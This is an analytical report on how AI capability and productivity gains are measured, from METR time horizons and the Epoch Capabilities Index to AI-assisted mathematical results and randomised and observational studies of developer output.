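The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

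If all the human completion times are too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the horizon has grown faster than the chart suggests.

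### Joining many tests into one scale

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare candidates who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores under the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units better should score 88%. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model has taken only an easy test and a new one only a hard test, a third model's scores on both show how far apart the tests are in difficulty.

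The units of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine how all other scores are scaled. A gain from 130 to 140 therefore may not represent the same practical improvement as a gain from 150 to 160. Stretching the top of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating one. Any claim that progress has sped up depends on the scale used, and is more credible when different kinds of scales agree.

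Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether that bend was real. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and a programming test called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises toward infinity as it approaches a definite date, and compared how well they predicted the results of later models. This is a stricter test than checking which curve fits the data most closely, because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still forecast badly.

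Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it, predicted these best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on at least one measure, so the test establishes that progress sped up, but not the exact shape of the curve. It also does not isolate the cause, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and using more computation for each answer within the same few months.

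Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration and were best fitted by a single straight line. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent reinforcement learning has prepared them for. If this difference explains the result, the 2024 acceleration was partly specific to the kinds of task that laboratories chose to train models on. But the test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed an acceleration.

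### Anthropic's speed-up

The trend changed a second time a year later, at a single company. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff so that METR could estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has large gaps because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

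EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said it had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the amount.

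Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also rises afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value, so part of the 1.9 may come from one unusually large model.

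A more basic objection concerns the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry's 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled with its first reasoning models, and because its models were the best available for a while, its trend was also the industry's. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had one doubling. If the whole field had sped up twice, it would now be improving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. On this view, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic a year late. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were too weak at the time to have caused it.

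Epoch's published scores partly support this. OpenAI's standard models gained about 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and about 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Anthropic's best public models gained about 13 points a year before September 2025 and about 22 a year in the nine months after. If AI assistance was speeding up research everywhere by then, OpenAI should have benefited too. But each rate is based on only two models, and each of the latest scores could be off by two or three points.

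The dates also fit this explanation less well than nostalgebraist suggests. Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier. The explanation works only if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale until late 2025, which outsiders can't check. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

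Future models should help to decide between the two explanations. If a late-arriving method caused the change, Anthropic's models would follow a new, steeper straight line. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, the line should keep bending upwards.

Even if AI's help did start the acceleration, its share depends on how one counts. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of research in which

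progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, the computers that run experiments, then progress doubles, with a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy the computers to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. There is no single right way to divide the credit, as with the transformer and the computers that ran it.

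### Problems that nobody had solved

The tasks behind these trends have known answers, so a model could in principle do well on them by having seen something very similar. Open problems test that possibility better, because no text contains their solutions.

In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since the end of the 1990s. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each name three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition or establish that there are none. Trying all the possibilities takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had brought the base down from 2 to about 1.31, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could bring it below some fixed number above 1. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps,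 which for large enough n is fewer than 1.1ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or the nth power of any other base above 1. It may still be too slow to be useful, and it leaves the P versus NP question open. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so their conclusions no longer follow.

OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Claude can't have learned it from that release. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), reports that OpenAI's version came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. With such a proof, people need only check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

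Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is evidence that people could follow the argument. The simpler proofs also suggest, but do not establish, that specialists could have found the missing idea with methods they already had. They had not found it in more than twenty years, perhaps because most believed no such algorithm existed.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture earlier in the year, which illustrates a different division of labour. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a simple inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space around each point, and here it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a rule has a polynomial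 inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions and above.

Readers can check the counterexample without Lean and without taking much on trust. They compute the determinant, then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A counterexample can be a major result without containing any new concept, because it is a formula that works. Finding it may take a deep idea or a very good search, and readers can't tell which from the formula alone.

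A proof produced with AI then settled the *Riemann hypothesis* in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns a function that starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the even negative numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard formula for estimating their number is off by at most about a million there.

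The choice of problem matters as much as its difficulty. A laboratory that tries thousands of obscure conjectures and announces only the ones it solves can make an ordinary success rate look impressive. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not raise this concern, because mathematicians had already singled the problem out as important. David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the twentieth century, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution in 2000.

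### Whether discoveries are coming faster

Famous cases don't show how much AI has changed the overall rate of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for changes in slope in public records up to mid-August, so it doesn't cover the autumn's results. It counted all discoveries, whether by humans or machines.

| Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
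|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 2 solved, plus half of another |
| Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No change of pace |
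| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | Last lowered in 2024 | No improvement |

The sharpest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. cURL and OpenSSL, which are widely used to transfer and encrypt data on the internet, each had several times as many reports as in all of 2025. Many of the new flaws are minor. Twelve of cURL's 15 AI-linked flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of its other 21. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had used. However, attacks can come years after a flaw is discovered.

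Mathematics had probably sped up, but Cunningham and Rush found this hard to establish. A doubling of preprints may reflect how easy papers have become to write. Problems listed in advance are better evidence, because nobody chose them to suit the solver. By August, AI had helped to solve three from the best-known lists, which is too few to show a trend. One was the Jacobian conjecture. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from Ben Green's list, and OpenAI's Astra answered half of another by constructing a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. The Riemann hypothesis is on the lists of Hilbert, the Clay Institute and Stephen Smale, so its proof is a single result that removes an entry from each.

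The records for improving existing algorithms showed no change in trend, which puzzled Cunningham and Rush. One of the seven records comes from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had made five contributions to it, worth a fairly small share of the total progress. Cunningham and Rush had expected more because other researchers had reported that a simple model could cheaply improve the best known solution to every optimization problem they gave it.

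One possible explanation is that developers have paid for an enormous amount of searching for security flaws, and perhaps for much less work on chess programs. Another is that a laboratory that finds a faster way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret. Anthropic also limited the help that the public version of Claude Fable 5 gives with developing frontier models, so outsiders could not use its full abilities on that kind of problem. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came two months after the study and is a faster algorithm, though it would not appear in any of the seven records.

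Laboratories often say their models made discoveries without expert prompting. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician obtained an earlier result connected with the Riemann hypothesis by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at it and leaving the mathematical choices to the model. Cunningham and Rush caution that such accounts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

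### Do language models only recombine what they have read?

Several critics have argued that a language model can't produce anything really new because it has only other people's text to work with, though their arguments differ. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that they stitch together word sequences by probability without reference to meaning. Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks generalise well among examples like those they were trained on and badly outside them. LeCun objected that errors accumulate over the tokens of an answer if the model can't recover from a mistake. With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a proof of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

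The arguments that generative AI repackages earlier technology all seemed to imply that models would make no new discoveries, and for a long time that held. In April 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel observed that models had memorized nearly every known fact and yet had not, as far as he knew, "made a single new discovery". A person who knew half as much might be expected to notice some connection that others had missed. This was a good argument at the time, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis alone is enough to answer it.

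LeCun's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that a model can't recover from its mistakes. A reasoning model can detect a mistake and go back, and a checking program can reject a faulty proof so that the model generates another. The meaning of "training data" has also changed somewhat since 2021, because reinforcement learning adds attempts written by the model rather than by people.

Part of the argument that models only recombine existing material holds up only because "recombine" can mean so many things. Every proof in Lean combines a few axioms and rules of inference, and every English sentence combines old words. In that sense everyone recombines, including Euclid. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on several existing theories and on a link to elliptic curves that other mathematicians had established, and nobody thinks less of the proof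 for that. A critic who wants to distinguish models from people needs a narrower definition of novelty.

A solution to an open problem can be new in at least three senses. A *result* is new if it is true and nobody knew it. A *combination* is new if nobody had put those methods together before. A *concept* is new if people go on to use it for other problems. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was new in all three senses, and number theorists have since used the technique he and Richard Taylor devised for it on other problems.

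The AI results are entirely new by the first measure. No text contained a 2^o(n) algorithm for 3-SAT, and the literature a model learned from mostly assumed that none existed. A system that could only repeat its sources would have repeated that assumption. The second measure is harder to apply, but a solution that specialists had missed for more than twenty years must at least have combined known methods in a way they had not tried. The strong claim that models can only reproduce or lightly rearrange what people have written is therefore false.

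The critics have a stronger case on the third measure. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review warning against AI companies' hype, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the summer's mathematical results looked less novel once experts had examined them. They wrote before the autumn's results, and their claim would now be hard to defend if it is about the novelty of results, though it may well be right about the novelty of concepts.

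The best current version of the objection is roughly that language models are extraordinarily good at searching among combinations of known methods when there is a way to check whether they have succeeded, but people still supply the concepts, decide which questions are worth asking, and build the checkers. The evidence fits this fairly well. Most of the advances are in mathematics and software, where results are easy to check, and METR found models weak at designing useful tests and at judging philosophical arguments. Marcus can add that he has long called for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and that a model whose proof is checked by Lean is close to one.

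This claim is much smaller than the critics' original one. Much human research also consists of looking for the right combination of known methods, and few mathematicians introduce a concept that others adopt. The weakness in judgment may also come from a lack of good training signals rather than from learning from text itself. That would make it a limit of present training, much like the one Yue and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

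The proofs of autumn 2026 are a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether the models have produced new concepts. This takes time to judge even in human work. The technique in Wiles's proof earned its reputation over the following years, as other mathematicians extended it to problems he had not considered.

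## Trials and field studies of AI at work

A proof in Lean is finished once the checker accepts it, but most work also has to satisfy the person who asked for it. Benchmarks usually measure only what a program can score. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents from 2024 until early 2026, contains 500 problems reported in real open-source projects. A model succeeds if its change to the code passes a set of automated tests, even if the change would not satisfy the person who asked for it.

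### From passing the tests to acceptable work

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of those projects whether they would accept changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. (A PR, or *pull request*, is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes it part of the program.) The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

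METR counted that 68% as a full score, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or didn't fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. Claude Opus 4's approval rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were over style, whereas the older model had failed the tests. The approval rate doesn't show that progress, much as progress on long sums doesn't show when an answer gets credit only if all of it is correct.

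METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. The accepted human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, so the study provides little evidence about large pieces of work.

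Automated tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, a project's tests often check for one particular fix, so they can reject another that works equally well. METR looked for this in 27 of the problems and found one case, so in its sample leniency was a much bigger source of error than strictness. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still lists tests that reject correct solutions as one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping the benchmark in February 2026. The other was contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

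The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since then, they have grown about fifteenfold. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but its figure of one half comes from models that few programmers still use.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

In 2026, OpenAI published two records of how its newest models performed on its own work. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the method. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

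EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the November update, which counts successes without human help. The agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

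OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose all the tasks were of the two types just mentioned, and the success rate for each type stayed the same. The overall rate would be 30% if monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks and 47% if it made up four tenths. Researchers who learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it would raise the overall rate without any improvement in the models. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent. OpenAI could separate these changes from improvements in the models by giving old and new models the same sample of tasks.

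In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, unless the intern is understood to work under direction. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

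An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using. Suppose it attempts a task that would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher needs 15 minutes to check the result. At a 46% success rate, the agent saves an average of about 1.4 hours per task, minus the 15 minutes of checking. The benefit shrinks quickly if checking takes an hour, or if a bad result goes unnoticed.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents worthwhile. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, though the question was hypothetical and concerned their own employer's product. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgment. How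 often people ask colleagues for help may be a better measure. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal records from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The inferred horizons are for an 80% success rate, not METR's usual 50%. For the same models, they were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's record and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models of September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate was about 12 minutes.

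The shape of METR's fitted curve explains why the figure is only twelve minutes even though the agents complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. The curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so OpenAI's two success rates for each month are enough to determine it if all tasks in a band are treated as having the same length (2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one).

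| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In this rough reconstruction, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. This fits Naam's claim that real-world horizons at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. His estimate of growth therefore depends on the success rate he chose. The bottom row is extrapolated well below the shorter of the two points used to fit the curve, so it is weak evidence by itself.

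In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he had data for, and that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company, but not the 33, because that figure compares each model with itself.

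Impossible tasks matter more, because a high success rate is very sensitive to them. If a fifth of requests are missing a file or contradict themselves, no agent can exceed 80% success, however short the tasks are. But this effect is probably too small to explain the 33-fold gap. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same reconstruction would put the 80% horizon on the remaining ones at about an hour and a quarter, and explaining the gap would require more than six hours. The record also lacks a human baseline. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had accepted, so OpenAI's researchers might not succeed at every task by the classifier's standard either.

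The objection to the index seems the strongest of the three. The 26.7-hour horizon was inferred from another index, and it exceeds the 16 hours at which METR had begun to call its own measurements unreliable. The units also differ, since a job that takes an OpenAI researcher one hour might count as two or three hours for METR's testers, who are new to each project. These differences could shrink the ratio a good deal, but they seem unlikely to remove it. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

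Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job one can leave to an agent unsupervised. But that doesn't mean progress on messy work is slow. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, subject to the caveat about delegation. METR also found that Claude Opus 5.5's designs for new AI tests were "borderline above the bar", while those of models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

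### Do developers produce more?

Success rates leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing, which a randomised trial includes. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

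Random assignment makes this trial convincing evidence about its 16 programmers, their projects and the tools they used. The trial also casts doubt on every survey in which programmers estimate their own gains. But working on mature code that the programmer knows well is close to the hardest case for an assistant, and the models used were out of date within months. When METR published its study of maintainers, it said that the gap between code that passes tests and code that is acceptable made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

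METR repeated the trial with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because the trial missed the cases where AI helped most. The trial randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Many developers no longer wanted to work without it, which made participants hard to recruit, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it.

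Observational studies don't require anyone to stop using AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the company's records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and the company met its goal in the tenth month.

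To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's output before they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with use. The second part is less certain, because a developer who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. These methods don't count the general surge of early 2026 as an effect of AI, so their estimates may be too low. The estimates vary widely, but all are below the doubling that the company could announce.

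He and colleagues found little sign that people were gaming the target by splitting one change into three, though this is easy to do. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. They note that none of this measures what the extra code was worth.

The gain varied widely. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. That fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. Seniority made little difference among engineers, but managers gained the most, perhaps because they had written little code before.

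An earlier study found a different effect of experience. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an estimate that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Beginners used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%, but only the experienced programmers produced more. The tools of 2024 mostly suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject, so users who could not tell good suggestions from bad ones had little to gain. That may be why the two studies differ, but they also cover different people.

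The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on AI spending, so they treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Over nine months, monthly spending per developer on one of its two AI tools rose from $42 to $856. The researchers also ran into a version of METR's problem when they tested whether AI users pulled ahead after each new model. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only 36 developers were still working without AI. They found no extra gain, but with so small a comparison group they might well have missed one.

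### Why more code means only slightly more software

At that company, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but that rate would not reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years.

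In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's internal data on which tools they used. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

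| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The most often quoted figure is the 180% increase in commits, but the increase shrinks to 30% by the time the work reaches users. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them attracted almost no users. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

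Simple arithmetic explains much of the shrinkage. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code. A tool that makes the writing ten times faster cuts those 40 hours to 4, and the whole job to 64. The process is then 100/64 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. In general, if a tool speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As the tool gets faster, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − s), which is 1.67 here, so going from ten times faster to infinitely faster adds little. The GitHub figures, a 2.8-fold increase in commits and a 1.3-fold increase in releases, fit the formula if producing commits was about 36% of the work behind a release, which is a believable share.

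The formula assumes that people can spend the hours they save on whatever is holding up the product. Demirer and colleagues use a model in which they can't. Code and human effort are separate inputs, and an *elasticity of substitution* describes how well more of one makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code without extra review is useless. They estimate 0.25. In their model the ceiling on the gain at one stage is

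(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the weight of the AI-produced input and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.5 this is the same ceiling as before. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.4, it falls from 1.67 to 1.19. An organisation that can move programmers into reviewing and testing should therefore get more from the same tool than one that can't.

Because of bottlenecks, large gains can also come late. Once the 40 hours of coding have shrunk to 4, the remaining 60 hours make up 94% of the job. If a later tool speeds up 20 of those hours tenfold, the total drops to 46 hours and the overall speed-up rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The second improvement covers half as many hours as the first but adds slightly more to the overall speed-up. The shift to automated review may bring a similar gain, if automated reviewers catch what people used to catch.

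The arithmetic doesn't prove that bottlenecks are the cause. The extra commits might be worth less than the old ones, or might go into hobby projects never meant for release. The GitHub figures cover only public code, and most commercial software is private. The estimate for releases is based on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. The study also includes only people who adopted tools by the end of 2025. Like the company's records, it measures the effect of that winter's models on people who were still learning to use them.

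Opinions differ even on what a large increase in code implies. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but much smaller than the increase in code.

### Comparing results across settings

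Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates for software may not carry over to other fields. They call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI so far. Most of the studies they review, in customer support, law, consulting and programming, found productivity gains of roughly 15 to 50%, but mostly with early tools such as chatbots and autocomplete.

Who benefits from AI also varies. He and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers benefited most, whereas Utrecht University describes the opposite pattern among programmers. He and colleagues also cite evidence that people perform worse when they use AI on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

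Such results are hard to compare when people use a tool in different ways, even if every study is a randomised trial. In one hypothetical trial of an AI tutor, teachers lead pupils in using it, and mathematics scores rise. In a second, schools only give pupils access to a tutor, and scores barely change. In a third, university students with a tutor get lower course grades than students without one.

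A trial that gives pupils access to an AI tutor measures the effect of offering the tutor, which can differ from the effect of using it. If one pupil in ten uses it and learns a great deal, the average barely changes, so a small average effect could mean either that the tutor is useless or that it is excellent but few pupils use it. That difference may not matter much to a school deciding whether to buy the tutor, but it matters a lot when judging what the technology can do.

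These imagined results could not establish that tutors work when a teacher is in charge if the trials also differed in the age of the students, the software, the subject, or whether the outcome was a test score or a course grade. Grades at the university might be lower because students let the tutor do work they needed to practise, but a difference in grades isn't enough to establish the cause.

Randomisation protects comparisons within a trial, but not between trials. To find out whether the teacher made the difference, researchers would have to give the same AI tutor to all the classes in one place and randomly assign some to use it under a teacher's direction. They would also have to work quickly, because the course and the analysis each take months, and by then the company has usually replaced the model.

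## What it takes to turn a model into a working product

The workers in those trials used finished products. Someone had already chosen a model, connected it to files and tools, written its standing instructions and decided what should happen when it made a mistake. Developers call this work *deployment*, and some of them think it now limits the value of AI at least as much as research does. If they are right, existing models could support far more useful products than anyone has built. ChatGPT is the best-known example of a product that made an existing model more useful.

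### ChatGPT as a product

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its release post that it made ChatGPT by further tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for ChatGPT. One of them, Jan Leike, said outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year before the launch.

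ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT mainly in its training data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. The release post shows the effect with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT produced an answer in which he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer included the correction that he had died in 1506. OpenAI also let anyone use the model for free on a web page.

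John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT and the earlier models differed little in raw ability on standard benchmarks. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted, partly because they could go back and forth with it. Liam Fedus, who also helped build it, said the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, though the conversational data turned out to help a great deal.

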